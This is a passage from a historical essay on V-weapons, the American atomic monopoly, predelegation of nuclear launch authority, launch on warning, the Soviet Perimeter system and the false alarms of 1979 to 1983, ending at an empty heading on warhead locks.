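6,000 V-2s × 7,500 hours = 45 million hours

69 million hours ÷ 24,000 fighters = about 2,900 hours per fighter

Rickhey estimated that the hundredth V-2 from the underground factory took 17,000 hours to build and the thousandth took 7,500, so 7,500 hours is a reasonable average for the whole run. On these figures, the original estimate holds only if Germany could build a complete fighter, including its engine, in well under half the time it needed for a V-2, which looks optimistic. But this calculation leaves out the V-1's warhead, the tunnels, the launch bunkers and years of development. The original estimate is easier to believe if it included some of these.

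The V-2's quoted price can mislead in the other direction, by understating what the rockets cost. The Survey's figure of 56,000 Reichsmarks was a projection for the ten-thousandth rocket, which was supposed to take only 3,500 hours of labor. Germany built about 6,000. At the projected price, those would have cost about 336 million Reichsmarks, and the actual production cost must have been higher because the earlier rockets took far more labor.

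Even if the total is correct, the 24,000 figure is more useful as a rough measure of industrial effort than as a count of the fighters Germany gave up. The Survey calculated that bombing had deprived Germany of about 14,000 fighters between July 1943 and December 1944, but doubted that the air force could have used them all, because it was short of pilots and fuel. Canceling the missiles would have done little about either shortage. The V-2 burned alcohol made mostly from potatoes, and the V-1 used low-grade fuel that could not replace aviation gasoline. The Survey also found that not much V-weapon production came directly out of the aircraft industry, although Hitler's insistence on the missiles sometimes seriously disrupted the industry's supply of labor and materials.

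### Operation Crossbow

Allied leaders overestimated the V-weapons too. In 1943 British experts calculated from photographs that the rocket weighed 60 to 100 tons, with a warhead of two to eight tons. Others worried that it might carry poison gas or germs. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, rightly dismissed the 70-ton rocket as nonsense, but then concluded that the whole program was a hoax.

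The Allies tried to destroy the weapons before Germany could fire them, in a bombing campaign called Operation Crossbow. It began with the raid on Peenemünde, which delayed the V-2 by perhaps two months. The RAF lost 40 bombers and 290 men in the raid. Reconnaissance aircraft then found concrete launching ramps for the V-1 across northern France. The Allies called these ski sites, and the Germans worked on 96 of them. Between December 1943 and June 1944, Allied aircraft flew more than 25,000 sorties against V-weapon targets and dropped over 36,000 tons of bombs.

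American commanders thought much of this was wasteful. In early 1944 the US Army Air Forces built copies of the ski sites in Florida and bombed them with every type of aircraft available. Fighter-bombers at treetop height did as much damage as heavy bombers, with less risk and expense. The British air commander, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, replied that German gunners would make low attacks more dangerous than the tests suggested, and he kept sending heavy bombers. In April General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, gave Crossbow priority over all other air operations. Gruen's figures support the American view. The RAF's heavy bombers flew nearly a sixth of the sorties but never put a site out of action for an estimated two months, the standard for serious damage.

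After the V-1s started to fall, the Allies used about a fifth of their heavy bomber strength against V-weapon targets in July and August. German crews still launched around 100 a day. The rate dropped only when Allied troops approached the launch sites in late August.

Gruen doubts that Crossbow delayed the weapons at all, but the Survey gives some reason to think it prevented a heavier opening attack. The ski sites could together have launched more than 1,000 V-1s in 24 hours, but the bombing made the Germans abandon them for simpler ramps. German factories never made more than about 3,000 V-1s a month, or 100 a day, so the Germans could not have kept launching 1,000 a day for long. Yet by Rickhey's estimate they had built about 10,000 by the end of June, which might have been enough for several days of the massed bombardment Hitler wanted.

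Germany had hoped for some of this, since one purpose of the missiles was to draw Allied bombers away from German industry. The cheap V-1 arguably justified its cost by doing so. It also tied up fighters, anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons, which together destroyed more than half of the V-1s that approached England.

Neufeld explains why the V-2 tied down fewer Allied forces than the V-1. The V-2 looked decisive because no defense could stop it, but this also meant that the Allies spent less on trying. When the first rockets landed, British investigators examined the wreckage and found that the warhead was no more powerful than the V-1's. Allied commanders then decided not to divert more heavy bombers from attacks on Germany.

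Neufeld's contrast fits the months after September 1944 better than the year before. Until late August 1944, the RAF dropped 12,000-pound bombs on huge concrete structures in France because it mistook them for rocket silos. Fear of the V-2 had diverted many bombers before the first rocket reached London.

The diversion also took less away from other Allied operations than the number of sorties suggests. In the winter of 1943–44, bad weather sometimes prevented attacks on Germany but not on France, so some bombers that flew against ski sites could not have attacked German factories that day. The Allies had enough aircraft to support the invasion at the same time.

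### The SS takes over

The army started the rocket program and protected it through the 1930s, but it could not keep control. After Hitler endorsed the V-2, Speer's ministry gained influence over production, and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, tried to take over as much of the program as he could. The rocket's managers helped him when they asked the SS for prisoners. Himmler's representative in the program was Hans Kammler, an SS general who had supervised the construction of the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Kammler directed construction of the underground factory, which belonged to a state-owned company directly controlled by the SS. He later took charge of firing the rockets.

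Hitler's belief in the V-2 helps explain why the SS took over the program, because it made the program worth controlling. The army's political decline and the shortage of workers also did much to make the takeover possible. Himmler wanted power over an important program, and there is no sign in the sources that anyone moved authority to the SS because the weapon required faster decisions.

This was a struggle among people, and they left no targeting choice to a machine. Hitler kept the larger decisions for himself. He ordered that the V-2 be used against London, set how many rockets the factories should build each month, and later ordered the shift to Antwerp.

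## The American atomic monopoly and the misjudgment of rivals

An American aircraft carrying one atomic bomb could do more damage to a city than all the V-2s Germany fired at London. No other country had such a weapon from August 1945 to August 1949. American leaders hoped this monopoly would give them leverage over the Soviet Union and protect Western Europe without a large army, and most expected it to last for years.

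Japan's surrender, six days after the bombing of Nagasaki, encouraged these hopes. Joffe argues that the bombs only confirmed a defeat that had already happened. By then, American aircraft had leveled sixty-six Japanese cities with ordinary bombs, and one raid on Tokyo in March 1945 had killed about a hundred thousand people.

### The bomb in diplomacy

President Harry Truman was at the Potsdam conference with Joseph Stalin in July 1945 when he heard that the first atomic test had succeeded. The physicist Frank von Hippel, reviewing a history of the monopoly in American Scientist (2010), writes that the news emboldened Truman, who gave Stalin only a hint of it. Stalin already knew about the American program, and after Hiroshima he made building a Soviet bomb his country's highest priority.

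Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, foresaw this reaction. A month after Hiroshima, he warned Truman that keeping the weapon from the Soviets would start "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character." Truman kept building bombs, and in June 1946 his envoy, Bernard Baruch, offered the United Nations a plan for international control of dangerous nuclear technology. Baruch had changed an earlier draft in ways that made the plan easier for Moscow to refuse. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called it a "veiled monopoly" for the United States.

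Baruch told the United Nations that no country would give up its "winning weapons" in return for mere words. *The Winning Weapon* (1980), which the historian Gregg Herken named after the phrase, argues that the United States was already deluding itself in 1946. American diplomats never turned the monopoly into an advantage in their talks with Moscow, probably in part because few people would have believed a threat to destroy Soviet cities over a disputed treaty or the makeup of an Eastern European government.

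The Soviets still took the danger seriously. In November 1947, nearly two years before his country had an atomic bomb, Molotov hinted that how to make one was no longer a secret. Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that such hints could discourage an American attack while the Soviet Union still had no bomb.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, and knew more of its secrets than anyone else. In late 1945 he gave three different forecasts of when the Soviets would catch up. In September he told the War Department they would need seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate fifteen to twenty, "more likely the latter."

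The table compares his last forecast with others that Gordin and Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, collected.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | about 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
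| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | December 1947 | not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. Vandenberg had expected it sooner, but nearly everyone else had expected it later. The CIA's forecasts became more precise but less accurate as its analysts worked on them. In a report on August 24, five days before the test, the analysts repeated their estimate that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953.

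On September 3 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes (Burr, 2009, a collection of declassified documents). On September 20, while scientists were confirming the result, another CIA office issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

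Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee that the agency's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb had been wrong by only a few months. That was true only of the mid-1950 date, which he had described to Truman as "remotely possible." Senator Brien McMahon then read aloud the agency's most probable date, which was wrong by almost four years.

### Why the forecasts missed

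Groves was confident partly because he thought little of Soviet engineers, and partly because an American and British trust that he ran had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium supply. Few people had looked for the metal before the war because it had few uses, yet most thought it was rare.

CIA analysts also judged the Soviet bomb program by its uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little good ore, so the analysts concluded that a large program was impossible. By 1946, however, the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Ural Mountains.

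The analysts also had evidence that they were wrong. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Pure calcium is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the amount implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of the metal a month.

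That June the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large reactors. But they decided that the known ore reserves could not support a project of that size. In a documented case of confirmation bias, they kept their estimate of the reserves and discounted the calcium.

The same June 1947 report contained a much better forecast, which the analysts treated as a worst case. They assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, when their first small reactor began to work. The Americans had then needed 31 months to test a bomb:

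June 1947 + 31 months = January 1950

This estimate was only about four months late. Later estimates moved away from it, partly because analysts believed Western export controls were depriving the Soviets of equipment.

Even the worst-case estimate used the pace of the American program as a guide to Soviet progress. The Soviets had spies, captured German specialists, an official American history of the Manhattan Project published in 1945, and the certainty that a bomb would work. The Nuclear Museum estimates that espionage saved them six months to two years. Without it, the first Soviet test would probably have come between early 1950 and the late summer of 1951, still well before the CIA's most probable date.

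Gordin argues that the physicists came closest to predicting when the Soviet Union would have a bomb partly by luck. They thought the science was the hard part and that Soviet physicists could master it in a few years. Groves was right that ore and factories were the real obstacles, but he did not expect Stalin to overcome them by stripping Eastern Europe of industrial equipment and sacrificing the needs of an impoverished population.

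Some forecasters counted the Soviet Union as having the bomb once it had tested one, and others only once it had a usable stockpile. Gordin finds the same vagueness in today's forecasts of human-level AI. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. The new Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, favored an early date for the Soviet bomb, while the Navy, perhaps worried about becoming obsolete, favored a late one.

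Groves's twenty-year forecast comes close to the fallacy of the last move. The other forecasters do not fit it well, since most expected a Soviet bomb within a decade and got the timing wrong. Burr writes that losing the monopoly was one of the reasons for NSC-68, an April 1950 policy paper that called for a huge increase in military spending.

### The stockpile and the Harmon report

While the monopoly lasted, the United States had few bombs to use. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these totals:

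| Year | Weapons | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |

Even these numbers overstate what was ready. According to a history posted by the human rights group ICAAD, the United States probably had parts for seven bombs in April 1947, and none was fully assembled.

Few officials knew this. In a 1949 speech recovered by the Federation of American Scientists, McMahon, the main author of the law that governed the weapons, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and said only a few people could answer. Because of the secrecy, hardly anyone could check the belief in the bomb against the actual number of bombs.

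In October 1948 the secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would achieve. The current war plan, TROJAN, called for strikes on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. The United States had only 50 bombs at the end of that year.

In May 1949, a committee of officers from all three services, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force, issued *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). The committee assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target and left the chances of getting through Soviet defenses to another study, so its damage estimate was closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

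On that assumption, the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. It could kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million, out of 28 million in the target cities. Oil refineries would suffer especially badly, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

The attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Harmon and colleagues expected most Soviet citizens to become more united and more willing to fight. The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, as its fuel and equipment ran out. This undermined the hope that the bomb could provide cheap security by replacing a large Western army, because the bomb could not stop a Soviet invasion.

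The committee still wanted the bomb used early, because nothing else could do such serious damage so fast and it would reduce casualties among the other Allied forces. The officers called the advantages of early use "transcending" and urged preparations to deliver as many bombs as possible.

The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the findings but called the psychological ones informed opinions about a controversial matter. Their caution was reasonable, since nobody knew how the Soviet public would react. The committee's other findings were better supported, although its members had to estimate Soviet stockpiles from limited information. The committee also discovered that the military's own intelligence committee had not received details of the planned atomic attacks, so it could not account for them when predicting how far the Soviet army would advance.

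### The Berlin blockade

In June 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin. In July Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says in its official history that the crisis nearly led to a military showdown.

The monopoly did not deter Stalin from starting the blockade or force him to end it quickly. American and British aircraft kept Berlin supplied for almost a year before the Soviets reopened the land routes on May 12, 1949, the date on the Harmon report. The Soviets also set up Communist governments across Eastern Europe during the years of the monopoly.

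It is harder to say what the bomb prevented. The Soviets did not shoot down the airlift's transport planes, and they never invaded Western Europe. Fear of the bomb may explain this restraint, but so may exhaustion after the Second World War. CIA analysts at the time thought a Soviet attack on the West unlikely, and Steury says later research has proved them right.

Burr gives the best evidence that the monopoly had restrained Stalin. He argues that the Soviet bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. But the scholar he quotes refers more broadly to Stalin's confidence in the Communist bloc's strength, which the Communist victory in China had also increased.

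### The argument for preventive war

Some Americans thought that the United States should attack while it still had the advantage. Their argument had three premises:

- The American lead is temporary, because the Soviet Union will build bombs of its own.
- Soviet leaders are so hostile that they will probably start a war once they are strong enough.
- A war after the Soviets have many bombs would be far worse for the United States than a war now.

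If cost is the only consideration, attacking makes sense only when:

cost of war now < probability of war later × cost of war later

Suppose a later war would kill five times as many people as attacking now. Attacking now would then save lives on average only if the chance of a later war were more than one in five. The argument therefore depends heavily on Soviet hostility, but even a hostile rival might never start the later war if it could be deterred indefinitely.

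People who accepted the argument had avoided the fallacy of the last move, because they expected the American lead to disappear and worried about Soviet bombs. An attack would have seemed less urgent if they had believed Groves's twenty-year forecast. Yet Groves himself wrote in January 1946 that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic weapons-making ability of any country it did not fully trust.

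Gian Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against an American ideal. Marc Trachtenberg's 1988 article *A "Wasting Asset"* also finds such thinking common up to 1954. This thinking became more public after the monopoly ended, when the United States still had a large lead. It had 299 weapons in 1950, while the Soviets could deliver only a handful even at the end of 1951.

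In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace." The State Department disowned the speech. Days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if someone gave him the order.

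Truman rejected preventive war in public that September, calling it a weapon of dictators. According to von Hippel, officials also had a practical reason to reject it, because they understood that a strike on the Soviet bomb program would be only the start of a major war. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) warned that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. The Harmon committee had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier. The argument for preventive war depended on the often unstated assumption that the United States could win quickly.

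Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded Truman in 1953, took the argument more seriously. That September, a month after the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device, he asked his secretary of state whether an endless arms race might oblige the United States to start a war at the best moment. By 1954 he had decided against it. He told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed preventive war. He also asked a group of officers what the civilized world would do with a ruined region stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok, a problem it would face even if the attack succeeded.

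### The case that the bomb did transform war

Some scholars would object to grouping the atomic bomb with the V-2. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call nuclear weapons arguably the most significant weapon system of modern history. They suggest that twentieth-century peace between the nuclear powers rested partly on each side's ability to destroy the other. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that scholars have underrated how central nuclear weapons were to American strategy.

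The later growth of the American arsenal supports this view. The stockpile of 1960 had a total yield of 20,491 megatons, almost 4,900 times that of 1949. The Harmon committee could expect the Soviet state to survive an atomic attack and keep fighting, but nobody could sensibly have expected it to do so after an attack with the 1960 arsenal.

By then the Soviet Union could retaliate. If nuclear weapons kept the peace, they did it by making both countries vulnerable, not by giving either one a decisive advantage. The people who called the bomb a revolution in war in 1945 were largely right about the weapon, but wrong about how much a small stockpile could do and how long the United States would be the only country to benefit.

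### Civilian custody and the president's decision

Truman did not personally order the attack on Nagasaki. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Truman Establishes Sole Presidential Authority* (2023), he never signed a directive to use either bomb, and he made his first decision about their use on August 10, 1945, the day after the attack. He had believed the targets were mainly military. When he learned how many civilians had probably died, he told the army it needed his permission to drop another bomb.

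The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of atomic weapons to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. On July 21, 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, military leaders met Truman at the White House and formally asked him to return the bombs to the armed forces. According to an account in the National Security Archive, one of their main reasons was that whoever would have to deliver the bomb should also have custody of it.

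David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, described the meeting in his diary, also in the National Security Archive. He argued that the law already allowed the president to hand over weapons in an emergency. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, complained that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy was going to weapons. Truman answered that the bomb killed women, children and other unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Three days later he announced in a statement that custody would stay with civilians (Truman Library, 1948).

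Royall had also asked the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defense and foreign policy, to decide whether the United States would use atomic weapons if war came. The council answered in September 1948 with a paper called NSC-30. In a draft titled *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, its staff advised against deciding in advance because nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war, warning that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster." Under the final paper, the armed forces had to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly, but the president would decide whether to use them.

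The president's formal control of the bomb did not guarantee him a free choice about using it. George Allen (1948), an assistant secretary of state, warned that the public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb, because voters would not accept American deaths that a shorter war could prevent. The war plan also opened with an atomic offensive, so a president who refused to order one would have had to fight without the main part of the plan.

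Authority over the bomb therefore moved upward during the years when American leaders expected the most from it. Their belief in its power was only part of the reason. Truman said he was concerned about the killing of civilians, and in the dispute over custody the armed forces were also competing with a civilian agency.

Central control also had few military drawbacks at the time. No enemy could destroy the American bombs in a surprise atomic attack, and TROJAN allowed about 30 days for the opening strikes, so an hour's delay to reach the president or move a bomb out of civilian storage would hardly have mattered. A president turned to predelegation only after the Soviets could threaten American forces with nuclear weapons.

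## Nuclear vulnerability and the delegation of launch authority

In March 1956 President Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy that would let commanders use nuclear weapons without first asking him. Eight years earlier Truman had refused even to give the armed forces custody of the bombs. The Soviet Union had since acquired nuclear weapons and the bombers to carry them. Top officials feared what Burr calls "decapitation," a Soviet first strike on the White House and other command centers, because a surprise attack on Washington could now kill the one person able to order a response.

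### Eisenhower's instructions to commanders

In late 1956 Eisenhower authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved wider instructions for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles. Historians had almost no documents about this until the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). A further set of papers at the National Security Archive shows what commanders could do:

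| Situation | What a commander could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines are about to strike the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting the president | Only military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
| Soviet strategic forces have attacked the United States | The head of SAC could order an attack on Soviet territory | Only if he could not reach the president |
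| Soviet forces have attacked American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces | Only if he could not reach the president or had to avert a catastrophic defeat; no attack on Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |

The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* justified delegating launch authority on the ground that an attack might disrupt communications. The commander had to make sure he was not acting on "accident or misinformation," and his authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass the authority further down, for instance to the general in charge of an army in Europe, without his specific approval.

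In delegating launch authority, Eisenhower was mainly worried that the president would be dead or out of contact. Short missile flight times probably did not prompt the delegation. Government analysts expected Soviet missiles to become a great threat to American cities only by the end of 1960, more than four years after his request. Only the air and sea defense rules assumed there would be no time to call the president.

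Some of the people who inherited the instructions disliked them. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, warned that a commander facing a large Russian attack could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy kept the instructions in force through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A few months after the crisis, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said he worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. He said only the president should decide whether to launch. Yet in March 1964 he recommended an updated version of the instructions to President Johnson, who approved it.

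The National Security Archive's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012) revealed a more dangerous provision in the orders. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, whichever country was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. It is unclear how this fitted with the limits in the table. According to notes of a meeting on October 14, 1968, also at the National Security Archive, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford explained that the orders were meant to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. His colleagues agreed that the orders needed to change. The next day, Johnson approved new orders that let commanders limit their response to one country and answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

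Unlike in the German case, the American records show both that launch authority moved down the chain of command and why. The reason was more fear of a rival's first strike than faith in America's own weapons. That fear was reasonable, since a nuclear attack on Washington could have killed the president and his successors together.

### Launch on warning

A president who launches on warning of an attack keeps the decision but has only minutes to make it. The first American missile-warning radars gave about 15 minutes' warning in the early 1960s. Satellites that detected the heat of missile engines raised this to 25 to 30 minutes in the 1970s. Another system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines near the coast, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

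A RAND report of 1975 estimated that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. During a false alarm in 1979, officers took almost six minutes to conclude that the attack was not real. Combining these figures, which come from different years, gives a rough idea of how much time a president would have had:

| Source of warning | Minutes of warning | Confirming | Launching | Left to decide |
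|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 15 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Satellite (lower figure) | 25 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Submarine missile (upper figure) | 7 | 6 | 7 | none |

Officials would need part of even the longest of these periods to find the president and explain the options. A president with two minutes to decide could do little more than accept or reject the warning officers' judgment, even without formally delegating any authority.

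The idea had prominent supporters. Jerome Wiesner, a scientist who advised Eisenhower, pointed out that early detection would let the United States fire its missiles before an attack destroyed them. Harold Brown, a former secretary of the Air Force, thought in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make a strike on American silos look risky and unattractive to Moscow. As President Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, he supported adding the option to the nuclear war plan.

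The objections, many of them collected by the National Security Archive (2019), began before the radars were ready. Government analysts noted that a commander can recall a bomber but not a missile, so a false warning would be far more dangerous once missiles replaced bombers. According to a witness, McNamara told a general in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if surviving an attack required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued that the sensors were not reliable enough. He added that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, and that the first explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later.

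Brown's side won. The inflated estimates of Soviet accuracy that Podvig describes strengthened the case for firing quickly. The policy began as a way to save vulnerable missiles. Although the missiles on submarines could have waited, SAC persuaded Brown that a quick response should include them and the bombers, because silo missiles alone would not achieve the war plan's objectives.

President Reagan's policy was to leave Soviet planners unsure whether he would launch on warning, without relying on it irrevocably. Soviet planners had at first doubted that their own warning systems were good enough for a quick launch, but became more interested in one as the systems improved. President Putin's remarks in October 2018 suggest that Russia has kept the option. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticized the American posture, but neither changed it as president. Congress later ordered a study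 of how to give the president more time, which became *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet leaders also feared a strike that would kill them and cut their communications before they could respond. Their answer in the 1980s was Perimeter, often called the dead hand, which the *3 A.M. Phone Call* collection describes as semi-automatic. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep underground bunker could launch special command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

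The officers in the bunker still had to fire the command rockets, but Perimeter then transmitted the order across the country automatically, without needing a surviving government or general staff. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading critic of quick-launch policies, was uneasy that the system combined so much automation with so few people. Perimeter may still have been operating in the early 1990s, but no one can trace how it developed unless Russia declassifies its records.

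The officers may have had more choice than their nickname suggests. How much a person decides depends on their instructions as well as the equipment. The American orders that Johnson changed in 1968 did not involve a machine, yet they required commanders to attack two countries without finding out which was to blame.

A system like Perimeter could even make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who are sure that someone will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might also automate its nuclear forces because it fears a coup. Automation would take power away from subordinates and let the government keep its weapons under the control of a few trusted people.

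### The trade-off as an inequality

A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, compares the danger of being unable to respond with the danger of firing by mistake. Delegation looks attractive when:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *m* × *M*

- *p* is the chance of a nuclear attack in a given year.
- *c* is the chance that such an attack would stop central command from responding.
- *L* is the loss if nobody responds.
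- *m* is the extra chance per year of a mistaken launch that delegation creates.
- *M* is the loss from a mistaken launch.

Suppose a government puts the chance of attack at 1 percent a year and the chance that its command would fail at 20 percent. It sets *L* at 100 units. It sets *M* at 500, because a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war that might otherwise never have happened. Delegation adds a 0.1 percent chance of a mistake:

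0.01 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.2

0.001 × 500 = 0.5

The government should keep control at the center. Suppose that its intelligence service exaggerates the enemy's ability to strike first, and the government comes to believe that command would fail in 80 percent of attacks. The left side rises to 0.8, and delegation looks attractive although the real danger has not changed. With the other numbers fixed, delegation looks better once the government puts the chance of command failure above 50 percent. If the government also doubles its estimate of the chance of attack, that threshold falls to 25 percent.

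Horowitz and colleagues also predict, without calculations, that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter both fit this prediction, but two cases are a weak test.

*L* is the hardest number to justify. Retaliation cannot bring back the dead, so much of its value lies in deterring an attack. But arrangements deter a rival only if it knows of or suspects them, and Eisenhower's instructions were among the government's most closely guarded secrets. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority. The secret instructions therefore did little to deter an attack, though they could still have helped American forces fight.

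The inequality also treats the chance of attack as fixed. But if one country prepares its forces to fire sooner, a nervous rival may do the same, and delegation could then increase the risk of attack that was supposed to justify it.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The chance of a mistaken launch depends on how often warning systems fail and how often nobody catches the failure. The 0.1 percent in the example would fit one serious false alarm a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it leads to a launch. American computers exceeded that false-alarm rate for a time, producing four false alerts from November 1979 to June 1980.

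On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Test software that simulated an attack had somehow fed into the live display. The same information appeared at Strategic Air Command headquarters and in the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off. The airborne command post from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war also took off, without him aboard.

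By Robert Gates's account, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, and then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed that everyone would be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom reported that other warning systems showed nothing. (The Archive links this call to the November alarm, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 3, 1980.)

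Officers had meanwhile compared the display with the satellites and radars, which were working normally and had detected no attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on a report in which Brown told Carter that the officers had noticed inconsistencies within a minute and had judged the warning false in less than six. Brown said that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, whereas Kimball writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's account is harder to reconcile with a heading in another National Security Archive collection, which states that eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack "was underway". Brown was responsible for the system he was defending, so his report may well be too reassuring.

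On June 3, 1980, a NORAD computer began putting the digit 2 in place of zeros in its messages, which reported 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, and the Pacific airborne command post took off. The sensors showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. The same fault returned on June 6. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip and badly designed messages. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, criticized poor management and inadequate computers.

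Three years later, on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite early-warning system falsely reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the system's command center. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that relations were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov decided that the alarm was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. He could not be certain until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed.

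According to Physics Today, Petrov judged the alarm false mainly because he expected the United States to begin a war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. He avoided automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. But his main reason would not have helped him recognize the American false alarm of 1979, when the screen showed a simulation of hundreds of missiles that programmers had designed to look like a real attack.

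If a machine had fired whenever the main display showed an attack, any of these alarms could have started a nuclear war. A machine that required satellites and radar to agree would have rejected the alarms, as people did, so independent sensors deserve some of the credit that usually goes to human judgment. People were more useful for catching errors that no designer had foreseen, such as a test program appearing as live data. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert, and that the country had to keep relying on the people who read the warnings.

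The political scientist Scott Sagan is less confident in those safeguards. He argues that officials might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Journalists asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert. An official answered that he hoped the Soviet system had safeguards as good as the American ones.

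### Locks on warheads and tighter control

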